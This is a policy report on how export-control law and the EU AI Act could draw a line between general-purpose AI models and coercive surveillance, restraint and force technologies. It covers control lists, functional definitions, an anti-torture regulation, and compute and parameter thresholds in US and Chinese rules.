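# How regulators can separate general-purpose AI from controlled coercive technology

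## How export controls decide what is covered

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from states they distrust. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or security uses. The same kind of laser, for example, can weld car bodies or serve in a weapon. A smaller part of the system aims to keep tools of repression from police forces and intelligence services that would use them against the public.

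Face recognition shows how hard it is to separate coercive technology from ordinary products in law. One company sells a system that unlocks an office door when the face in front of it matches a staff photograph. Another sells a system that searches an identity database for everyone in footage of a street protest. Both measure the features of a face and compare them with stored ones, and much of the code may be the same. A regulator who wants to require a licence for the crowd search but not the door lock has to describe the difference in terms that an exporter can apply to a product before anyone has misused it.

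In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of US dual-use controls, proposed a licence requirement for face recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" (BIS 2024). It left out systems that only check whether a person may open a device, a car or a building. Some products don't fit clearly into either group, and lawyers writing in National Law Review asked about systems that scan travellers' faces in airports. The proposal seems to have been withdrawn in 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists a proposed rule on crime-control items among those the department withdrew that year, and it is probably this one.

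### Who writes the lists

Most export control starts from a control list, an official list that describes in technical terms the items that need an export licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, maintains the common lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. Officials revise the lists every year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions new wording for lasers and imaging sensors, and the removal of certain temperature sensors that members no longer consider militarily significant.

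According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Wassenaar members agree on the lists by consensus, but the commitment is only political, and each state applies the lists through its own law and at its own discretion. Consensus also gives every member, including Russia, a veto. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that the war in Ukraine was still affecting the work of Wassenaar and related groups in 2025, though they made incremental updates.

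In the United States, BIS turns the common lists into its Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It can also add entries that no other country has, and the face recognition entry would have been one of these. The EU has a single list for all its members, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, but national authorities grant or refuse the licences, which EU law calls authorisations. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission added the 2025 decisions of Wassenaar and two other groups to Annex I in September 2026. Even an uncontroversial change can therefore take most of a year to become law.

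### From product to licence

Suppose an American company wants to sell a foreign buyer an automated fingerprint retrieval system, which police use to match crime-scene prints with prints on file. BIS's guide for exporters, *Steps for Using the EAR*, has 29 steps, but the company's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

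A company first classifies its product by finding the entry on the Commerce Control List that describes it. It can do this alone or ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a duty to answer. Misclassifying a product does not excuse exporting it without a required licence. Fingerprint retrieval systems, for example, have an entry, and BIS controls them for "crime control" reasons. A product that matches no entry falls into a residual class called EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

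The company then looks up the destination on BIS's Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. An X where the row meets the column means the export needs a licence. The crime-control column that applies here has an X for most countries.

The company next checks the end user, who will finally use the item, and the end use, which is what they will use it for. It has to make sure that nobody in the deal, including middlemen, is on the list of persons whom BIS has barred from US exports, and that the end use is not prohibited, as a nuclear or chemical weapons programme would be. These checks apply to EAR99 items too. A rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or recipient is called a catch-all control. The EU has several, including one for unlisted items that the authorities have told the exporter are for weapons of mass destruction, or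 for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

BIS tells exporters to watch for "red flags", such as a customer who declines the installation that normally comes with the product, or an order for 120-volt equipment from a country with a 220-volt supply. If there are red flags, the exporter must investigate. If there are none, it may generally take the customer's word, but it may not deliberately avoid learning about the end use, for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing it.

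If the export needs a licence, the company can look for a licence exception, a standing permission to export under stated conditions without applying. The EU equivalent is a general authorisation, and EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* lists ten friendly destinations, including the United States and Japan, for which such permissions exist. Some American exceptions apply only to items whose list entry allows them, and the fingerprint entry allows none of these. So the company will probably have to apply for a licence. BIS reviews crime-control applications case by case, and generally favourably, unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that someone will use the item to abuse human rights. It can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions.

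Afterwards the company must keep its records for five years, and BIS may check on recipients. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose good faith it has not been able to confirm. It removed four firms from that list in April 2025 after verifying them, according to PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List*.

The EAR do not cover software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software and the files for making a gun. Lawyers call this the public-domain exemption, and the Wassenaar lists have a similar one.

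### Form and function

A prison service can lock a location-tracking bracelet on a man under house arrest, and a care home can put one on a woman with dementia so that staff know if she wanders out. The two bracelets might have the same battery, radio and clasp.

A form-based definition uses measurable features of the product, which for the bracelets might be the range of the radio or the strength of the clasp. An exporter or customs officer can check these on a data sheet and quickly tell whether the rule applies, but no such measurement separates a bracelet used on prisoners from one used on patients. A function-based definition depends on what the product does or is meant to do. BIS uses this kind for the bracelets. Its entry covers devices that record or report the location of confined persons "for law enforcement or penal reasons", and a note excludes devices that keep memory-impaired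 patients in a medical facility. This draws the line where most people would want it, but the exporter has to know the bracelet's purpose, which the product itself doesn't show. Because the patients are confined too, the distinction depends entirely on who is confining the wearer and why.

### Five tests

Regulators have drawn the line in five main ways, and real rules usually combine several of them.

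The simplest way to decide what a rule covers is to set a technical threshold, a number above which the rule applies. Technology law often does this. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For face recognition, the threshold might be the number of faces compared per second. A busy airport could exceed it, while a secret police force searching recorded footage slowly could stay below it.

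Another test is what the software does. In 2024 BIS separated identification, finding out who somebody is, from authentication, confirming that they are who they claim to be. Strictly speaking, an office door lock that recognises any of 400 employees without a badge is identifying them, even though it seems harmless, so BIS needed a further exclusion for items that give individuals access to devices or facilities. Governments also used this test to control the tools behind intrusion software, which covertly enters phones and computers, and the wording led to a long dispute with security researchers.

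A test of design purpose looks at what a product's makers set out to build. EU law counts a dual-use product as a cyber-surveillance item if its makers "specially designed" it for watching people covertly through data in computer or telecommunications systems. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses. A face-matching program written to sort holiday photographs would not be covered under this test, even if a police force found it very useful.

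The recipient test depends on who the customer is, regardless of what the product does. In the same 2024 proposal, BIS defined a class of foreign security bodies by their powers "to arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force". The class included contractors and data centres that do such work for the police, and excluded ambulance and fire services. The proposal would have required a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to one of these bodies in a country under a US arms embargo or on a short list of embargoed states and state sponsors of terrorism.

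Finally, export controls can cover an item because of its intended use. Under Article 5 of the EU regulation, whose text is in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, an unlisted cyber-surveillance item needs an authorisation if the authorities have told the exporter that it is or may be for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. The guidelines of the Council of the European Union require positive knowledge, so the mere possibility of misuse does not count, although an exporter cannot simply avoid finding out.

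Of these, only the threshold defines a product by its form. What the software does and what its makers designed it for concern its function, and the recipient and the intended use are not properties of the product. Exporters tend to like controls based on recipient and use. When BIS asked the public in 2020 about controls on surveillance technology, eleven of the 22 comments favoured controls on end uses and end users instead of lists. They argued that such items are widespread and have many uses, so a list broad enough to stop abuse would also stop a great deal of ordinary trade and would soon be out of date. The argument is fair, but it also suits sellers, because a list binds them whatever the customer says, while a rule about use depends largely on what they know.

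### Why general-purpose AI strains the system

General-purpose AI models, two of which came under a US government order in June 2026, make most of these tests harder to apply. One model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up a working model. The same unmodified weights can summarise patient notes for a hospital and sort informers' reports for a secret police force. *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, compares the change from older, narrower systems to the difference between a calculator and a computer. A computer's maker knows much less about what people will do with it than a calculator's maker does.

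A model might fall under either of two categories in control lists, software and technology, and Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI sets out the condition for each. Software is controlled if a list names it, or if its makers specially designed or modified it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning technical information, is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A general-purpose model does not easily meet either condition.

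Brockmann suggests looking for purpose in how developers made the model. Basic learning algorithms are so widely useful that they would rarely count as "required". Training data can reveal more, because developers choose, label and structure it with a goal in mind. Months spent labelling images of armoured vehicles, for example, are good evidence of what a model is for. This approach works for custom military systems, and Brockmann notes that many arms producers prepare their own data or commission it. It is little help with a general-purpose model that a security service buys off the shelf, and he concedes that controlling all such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

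The public-domain exemption generally excludes open-weight models from the rules because anyone can download and run them, while a weaker model that a company keeps private may be covered. The exemption comes from rules about published research and software sold in shops, and its effect on AI depends on what developers decide to release.

A model's weights are a file, so a developer can send them abroad without a customs officer seeing them. EU law counts this as an export, whether the exporter transmits the software electronically or makes it available electronically to people outside the Union. Proving that the export happened may take a specialised audit with digital forensics.

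Many companies keep an AI model on their own servers and sell access to it over the internet, so they may not need to send the weights abroad at all. A police officer in another country could have such a model read ten thousand private messages while the weights stayed in a data centre in Virginia. Rules about items that cross borders fit this case badly. The officer has the full function of the product but no copy of it, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. However, remote access makes it easier to apply the tests of recipient and intended use, because a company that runs the model itself can record what customers ask for and close their accounts. It loses both powers once it hands over the weights.

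## Which functions count as coercive

Before drafting a control, a regulator has to state the harm it is meant to prevent. A company that runs its own AI model can monitor what customers ask for, but both the company and the official who reviews its licence application need to know which requests should concern them. "Misuse" is too broad, because people can misuse almost anything. "Human rights abuse" is a judgement about what somebody did, so it is hard to apply to a product that nobody has used yet.

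Some laws already classify technology by what it does to people. Most cover objects such as shackles and pepper spray, and one covers AI.

### The EU Anti-Torture Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), usually called the Anti-Torture Regulation, replaced a 2005 law. It first defines torture as severe pain or suffering that an official deliberately inflicts, or lets someone else inflict, for a purpose such as getting a confession or frightening someone. Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment is a lower category that requires less pain and no particular purpose. Pain that comes only from a lawful penalty doesn't count, but the EU never accepts the death penalty as lawful.

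The regulation sorts goods by whether they have other uses. Annex II lists goods with "no practical use" except execution, torture or ill-treatment. Nobody in the EU may export, import or broker these, or train people abroad to use them, and practically the only exception is for museum exhibits. Annex III lists goods, mostly police equipment, that could be used for torture but also have legitimate uses. Exporters need a licence for them. Annex IV lists drugs that executioners use in lethal injections, which also require a licence.

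The European Commission replaced Annexes II and III in 2025, adding nine categories of banned goods and six of licensed ones, according to its *Anti-torture measures*. The examples below come from the new lists in its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025).

| Type of product | Banned | Licensed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuffs | Thumb-cuffs; cuffs made to be anchored to a wall or floor | Leg cuffs | Ordinary handcuffs |
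| Electric shock | Belts, sleeves and cuffs that a restrained person wears | Stun guns, shock batons, dart guns | A device someone carries for their own protection |
| Chairs and beds | Those with shackles; cage beds and net beds | | Chairs, boards and beds with only straps or belts |
| Irritant chemicals | Remote-controlled dispensers fixed inside prisons; drone equipment that sprays injurious amounts | Pepper spray, water cannon | Anti-burglar fog machines; chilli sauce |

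Some of these lines are set by measurements. Ordinary handcuffs, for instance, must be between 150 and 280 mm long when locked, including the chain. Others depend on a design detail, such as whether a chair has straps or shackles. For drones, the ban covers the spraying equipment, and a note excludes the aircraft. Likewise, a launcher that fires rubber bullets needs a licence even when mounted on an unmanned ground vehicle, but the annex does not list the vehicle.

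Taken literally, "no practical use" would cover very little, because almost every product has some use. A gang chain, which shackles several prisoners together, stops them from running away. It was on the licensed list until 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025) explains its move to the banned list by citing UN rules on the treatment of prisoners. These forbid inherently degrading or painful restraints because they achieve nothing legitimate that standard hand or leg restraints could not. In effect, the Commission asked whether a milder tool would do the same lawful job, which is a more useful question for a regulator.

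The drugs in Annex IV are the closest parallel to general-purpose AI. An anaesthetic has the same effect on a surgical patient and a condemned prisoner, so regulators cannot separate the two uses by describing the drug. The EU lists only products that a country with the death penalty has approved or used for executions. It gives a general permission for exports to countries that have made an international commitment to abolition. For other destinations, officials must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds to believe someone might use the drug in an execution. Drug manufacturers had objected to this use of their products, which probably made the rule easier to introduce.

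It is hard to tell how well the regulation works. In December 2025 the European Commission concluded that member states were implementing it satisfactorily, but the Commission administers the law it was reviewing. Member states must publish yearly reports on their licensing. In *Uncovering the Limits of Transparency*, Chandler (2025) looked for several states' reports and found none for many of them, so outsiders often can't check what officials have approved. Campaigners think the lists are too short. In *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* (2025), the Omega Research Foundation welcomes the revision but calls for a ban on direct-contact shock weapons and for licensing of ordinary handcuffs and police batons.

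The regulation has a large gap for AI. Its annexes list physical goods, each tied to a customs code, so they exclude spyware and face recognition software.

### American and British lists

The fingerprint systems described earlier fall under one of several "crime control" entries on the US Commerce Control List. BIS's *Crime control and detection* gives the purpose of these controls as promoting human rights throughout the world. *Group A — Systems, Equipment & Components*, a copy of part of the list, has entries for batons and whips, for police helmets and shields, for execution equipment, and for restraints from handcuffs to straitjackets. Another entry covers "specially designed" implements of torture, such as thumbscrews and spiked batons.

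The American and European lists differ on some objects. The EU bans shock belts, while the United States puts them in the same entry as handcuffs, an entry with a generally favourable licensing policy. The EU also bans whips with several lashes, which the United States can license.

BIS sometimes reclassifies items. It used to list thumb-cuffs with ordinary restraints, but later moved them to the torture entry, where the policy is to refuse license applications, because it was generally refusing applications for thumb-cuffs anyway. In a 2010 rule, BIS explained that the instruments named in the torture entry are only examples, and that the entry covers any specially designed implement of torture. That makes the entry flexible, but it also lets the maker of a painful device argue that its purpose was restraint.

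In October 2020, BIS changed how it judges license applications. It had previously looked for civil disorder in the destination, or evidence that the government there may have violated human rights. BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) shifted attention from the government's record to the item. According to Clifford Chance's *Amending the Way Export Licenses Will Be Granted (or Not)* (2020), decisions would now rest partly on official assessments of whether the items could be used to commit or enable abuses. Including items that enable abuses matters for software, which rarely hurts anyone directly. The 2020 rule lists abuses involving censorship, surveillance, detention and excessive force.

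The same rule extended this review beyond the crime-control entries. It now applies to items that need a licence for any other reason except short supply, if the recipient could use them "specifically to violate or abuse human rights", according to the text on CustomsMobile as of February 2026. An official reviewing an export of advanced chips, which BIS controls on national security grounds, can therefore refuse because the buyer runs a mass surveillance centre. However, the extension creates no new licence requirement, so BIS will not review the sale of software that needs no licence.

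The Human Rights List in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) comes from the three annexes of the EU regulation, which Britain kept when it left the Union. A separate Security and Human Rights List comes from Britain's own Export Control Order. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's version of the regulation, so the 2025 changes took effect there on 20 August of that year. A week later, the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/24* (2025) described the implications for England, Scotland and Wales as still under consideration. At that point, exporters in Northern Ireland and Great Britain were working from different lists of torture equipment.

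### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals with software directly. It mostly regulates practices, meaning a kind of AI system together with a way of using it. Several of the practices it bans are coercive in the ordinary sense:

- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
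- sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, religion or political opinions
- live face recognition and similar remote identification by police in public places.

Despite the ban on live recognition, police may use it to look for kidnapping victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes, if a national law allows it and a court or an independent authority approves. The word "solely" limits the ban on crime prediction. Police may use software that supports a human assessment, if the assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The same risk score can therefore be legal or illegal depending on how much the officer relies on it.

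The tier below the bans covers "high-risk" uses, including many in policing, migration and the courts. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Systems that only authenticate people fall outside the high-risk biometric category, much as they fell outside BIS's 2024 proposal.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the ones for policing and migration until December 2027 at the latest. The bans are therefore the safer part to borrow from for a regulator looking for settled law.

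The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. If a police force later uses such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The exemption is large because domestic intelligence services are among the bodies most likely to search crowds for dissidents, and they will normally describe this work as national security.

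The Act also covers only systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there, so it does not stop a European company from selling a foreign police force a system that would be illegal in the EU. The Anti-Torture Regulation, by contrast, restricts trade with countries outside the EU and leaves it to member states to outlaw torture at home.

### A working list of functions

Together, these laws cover six things an authority can do to someone without consent. The table is this report's working list, and no government has adopted it.

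| Grade | Function | What the authority does | Example | Treatment in existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify | Finds out who a person is | Searching a crowd for known faces | US entry for fingerprint systems; AI Act ban on live recognition |
| 2 | Track | Follows a person's movements, contacts or behaviour over time | Location tags; monitoring social media accounts | US entry for location bracelets |
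| 3 | Intrude | Takes private information from devices or communications | Spyware; wiretaps | US rules on interception devices; EU controls on cyber-surveillance |
| 4 | Decide on detention | Uses software to choose whom to arrest, hold or release | A score that ranks people by risk | AI Act ban on prediction from profiles alone |
| 5 | Confine | Physically keeps a person in place | Leg cuffs; restraint chairs | EU annexes; US restraint entry |
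| 6 | Apply force | Hurts or incapacitates a person | Shock batons; rubber bullets | EU annexes; US entry for batons |

The grades rise as the function gets closer to the person's body and, roughly, as its effects become harder to undo. They are a default for how strong a justification an exporter should need, not a measure of the harm in any one case. For example, a journalist whose phone has been infected with spyware for a year may well be worse off than a drunk person who spends an hour in handcuffs.

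Current export law is weakest at Grade 4. None of the export lists described above has an entry for software that helps choose whom to detain, though a general-purpose model can do this with little adaptation by reading case files and ranking the people in them. Grades 5 and 6 normally need hardware, so a model reaches them only when someone connects it to a lock, a robot or a weapon.

Some of these choices are debatable. The list leaves out censorship, which BIS named in 2020, because blocking a message acts on speech and doesn't identify, hold or hurt anyone. A regulator could add it, though ordinary spam filters do something technically similar. The list also leaves out weapons built for armies, because military lists already cover them. The words "authority" and "without consent" exclude office door locks and phones that owners unlock with their faces.

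### Three hard cases

Suppose hospital staff strap a confused patient to a bed so that he doesn't pull out a breathing tube. They are confining him, possibly without his consent. If a court has committed him to a psychiatric ward, the hospital is also exercising public authority. Function alone therefore can't exclude the bed straps from grade 5. The EU leaves straps and belts uncontrolled but bans shackles, cage beds and net beds, even for hospitals. This works because a hospital can manage without shackles, but it would fail if hospitals and torturers needed the same model of bed.

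A prison tag is easier to classify than to judge. It tracks the wearer, and if it enforces a curfew it also helps to confine them. But someone who wears a tag at home would probably otherwise be in prison, so it may leave them freer. Tags can also extend control to people whom no court has convicted. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) includes GPS tagging among the technologies that governments use on migrants and asylum seekers. Grading the tag 2 or 5 therefore means only that, before it is exported, someone should ask who will wear it. The grade doesn't settle whether the tag is good or bad.

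A judge may approve a wiretap on a suspected kidnapper, but the same equipment can record an opposition leader's calls just as easily, with or without a warrant. BIS's *Control Policy* sets separate licensing rules, outside the ordinary chart of countries, for devices that are primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. "Primarily useful" is a more workable standard than "no practical use" because a product can have a lawful use and still be controlled. The licensing officer can then consider the warrant, along with how independent the judges in the buyer's country are.

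All three cases belong on the list even though the use may be legitimate, so a regulator who treats "coercive" as a synonym for "abusive" will have trouble with them. Handcuffs and thumb-cuffs are both coercive, but handcuffs are often lawful, while the EU and BIS see hardly any lawful use for thumb-cuffs. Products like handcuffs call for a licence, and products like thumb-cuffs call for a ban or a policy of refusal.

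### Whether coercion lies in the tool

A sceptic could argue that coercion lies in the institution and what it does, so any list of coercive tools will burden harmless buyers and miss harmful ones. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (October 2026) gives this view a good deal of support. It covers face recognition, phone extraction, spyware, social media monitoring and the mass interception of communications. It uses the term "authoritarian use" to mean a state using these technologies to control a population or wear down the rule of law, and it applies the term to democracies as well as dictatorships.

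In EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026), Privacy International describes case studies of face recognition in Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. It also discusses the US State Department's screening of student visa applicants' social media accounts. Much social media monitoring needs only software for reading public posts, which advertisers also use. Privacy International adds that authoritarian use is not limited to unlawful use. This complicates the wiretap case, since a warrant under a bad law would be a weak safeguard, and it complicates any export rule that relies on a short list of hostile countries.

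Privacy International agrees with the sceptic only in part. One of its key findings is that some technologies are disproportionately intrusive by design and that nobody should use them. The Omega Research Foundation (2026) makes a similar distinction among electric shock weapons. It accepts that police have some legitimate use for weapons that fire electrodes from a distance, for example against an armed attacker, but it wants a ban on shock devices that work by direct contact or that prisoners wear, because their design makes people comply through pain. If Omega is right that ordinary restraints will do, a well-run prison has no more need for a shock belt than a badly run one.

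The strength of this reply depends on what else the product can do. It is strong for shock belts and reasonably strong for spyware, which has few uses apart from breaking into other people's phones, although governments argue that some of those break-ins are lawful. It is much weaker for products that identify and track people, since airports, shops and worried families all buy them. A general-purpose AI model has more harmless uses than anything on these lists, so the sceptic is mostly right about the model itself, but not about everything that people build with it. If a company connects a model to police files and sells the result as a system for choosing whom to arrest, that product has few other uses, and a regulator can describe it in a list.

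## Defining by technical thresholds

Officials who draft export controls usually look for a number first, even when their real worry is how the product will be used. The number might be an encryption key length, a processing speed or the amount of computing used to train an AI model.

### Why officials like numbers

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed restricting the export of several dozen technologies. One is the engineering for factories that can make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year on a single production line. A factory's engineers can tell at once whether that applies to them, and so can a judge with no knowledge of polysilicon. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters' questions, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that specific technical indicators give companies a clear boundary and make the policy easier to carry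 out.

Numerical thresholds are also easy to use across legal systems. All 42 Wassenaar members can copy the same figure into their own laws and mean the same thing by it, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on what "internal repression" means.

A numerical threshold is useful only if it measures something close to the harm. The EU can define ordinary handcuffs by their length because length affects what the cuffs do to the wearer. Such a measure is hard to find for most information technology, and the best one governments ever had was the length of an encryption key.

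### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper can try every possible value. Each extra bit doubles the number of values to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Key length was close to an ideal threshold for export control because it was exact, the maker knew it, and it directly affected whether American intelligence agencies could go on reading foreign messages.

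Until 1996 the US State Department licensed most encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed with software publishers to quickly approve mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, produced one version with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

The 40-bit limit soon became outdated. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. A few months later, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) recommended at least 75 bits for ordinary commercial use and about 90 for anything that had to stay secret for 20 years. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit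 key in three and a half hours.

By then the Clinton administration had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. It let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to get the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

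Software companies complained, with some reason, that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

Export controls on encryption raised constitutional questions about free speech. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with the source code of several ciphers printed in the back. The department allowed the book but classified a floppy disk holding the same code as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish a cipher he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government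 changed the rules before the rehearing.

From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a one-time technical review. The Wassenaar members had set a 64-bit limit for mass-market products in 1998 and dropped it in 2000. The control lists still include a 56-bit threshold, but exemptions for mass-market products keep most everyday software out of the licensing system.

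The 40-bit rule probably kept strong encryption out of many people's browsers for several years, so one could defend it as a delaying measure. But a large share of websites still supported the weak 1990s export-grade keys after the policy ended, and in 2015 security researchers showed that they could trick browsers into using them.

Encryption controls based on key length failed because computers got faster and foreigners could write the same software, even though key length was the right thing to measure. A threshold for coercive AI would face both problems, and regulators would also have to find a number that measures coercion.

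### Listing AI by name

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, which told the Commerce Department to find and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS started in November 2018 by asking the public about 14 broad areas, from biotechnology and quantum computing to hypersonics. One area was advanced surveillance, with faceprints and voiceprints as the examples. Another was AI, which BIS divided into 11 kinds:

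- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards
- computer vision
- expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning, including game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
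- AI chipsets.

BIS was only requesting comments and never proposed to require licences for everything on the list. Still, the list covered nearly the whole field of AI. Computer vision alone includes parking cameras and tumour detection, and planning software can include chess engines. BIS received more than 200 comments, many from technology companies, universities and trade associations. They warned that broad controls would push research and customers to other countries, and pointed out that much of the technology was already public.

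When BIS did control a piece of AI software, in January 2020, the entry was tiny. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, meaning pictures and 3D scans of the Earth's surface, and only if the software did four things:

1. It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
2. It evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation between the examples.
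3. It trained the network on them.
4. It then found the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

A program that did the same job from a command line, without a graphical interface, fell outside the entry. BIS made the entry temporary and renewed it a year at a time.

The 2018 list named fields of research, which no exporter could use as a test, and the 2020 entry described something close to a single product. BIS evidently had trouble finding anything in between. Neither used a numerical threshold, but BIS chose one when it tried again to control AI models.

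### The American line at 10^26

Training a model adjusts its weights through a huge number of additions and multiplications, which developers count as operations. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule best known for limiting chip exports. It also created the first US control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export a model's weights if its developer hadn't published them and training had taken at least 10^26 operations.

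Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips from 2022, would need about a year to do that much arithmetic at a third of their peak speed. So the threshold separated a few rich laboratories from everyone else, and a university could be quite sure that its models fell below it.

BIS saw that a fixed threshold would go out of date, so its rule would not have applied to closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. As open models improved, the effective limit would have risen. The rule also had an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, which indirectly added a test based on the recipient.

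Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier. These objections were mainly to the chip limits, so the episode is weak evidence against compute thresholds in general. The administration dropped the rule before anyone could learn whether exporters could work with its threshold.

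A compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations three years later using about 4 × 10^24, less than a twentieth of the limit. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes even less computing.

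### China's draft list

The Chinese proposal of October 2026 uses the same figure. China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published it as Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the restrictions would apply to installing a listed model on servers abroad but not to foreigners using it over the internet.

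The thresholds are in an annex. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) sets out the thresholds for models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

| What the entry covers | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| Large models (any one condition is enough) | Training took at least 10^26 operations; or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters; or it ranks in the world's top 10 |
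| Agents that plan | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and at least 90% success on the subtasks |
| Agents that work together | At least 60 at once, at least 85% agreement, and no more than twice the time a single agent takes |
| Agents that use tools | At least 200 outside tools, at least 90% accuracy in choosing between them, and at least 90% success in combining three or more |
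| Agents that make fast decisions (all conditions needed) | At least 20 steps deep or at least 10 agents at once; decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; better than 90% of humans on standard games |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. An inspector could count them from the file, so parameter count is the easiest of the three model conditions to check. The file doesn't show how much compute was used in training, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records for that. But parameter count is a crude measure of ability, partly because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they process.

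Unlike the other two conditions, the ranking condition depends on what competitors do, so a developer could fall under the control because a rival withdrew a model, or drop out of it because three rivals released better ones. It also needs an agreed ranking, and leaderboards often disagree. But it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does.

Rong's examples show how the conditions interact. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, below that threshold, but it ranks in the top 10, so the rule would cover it if DeepSeek had not published the weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for published weights does not apply to it.

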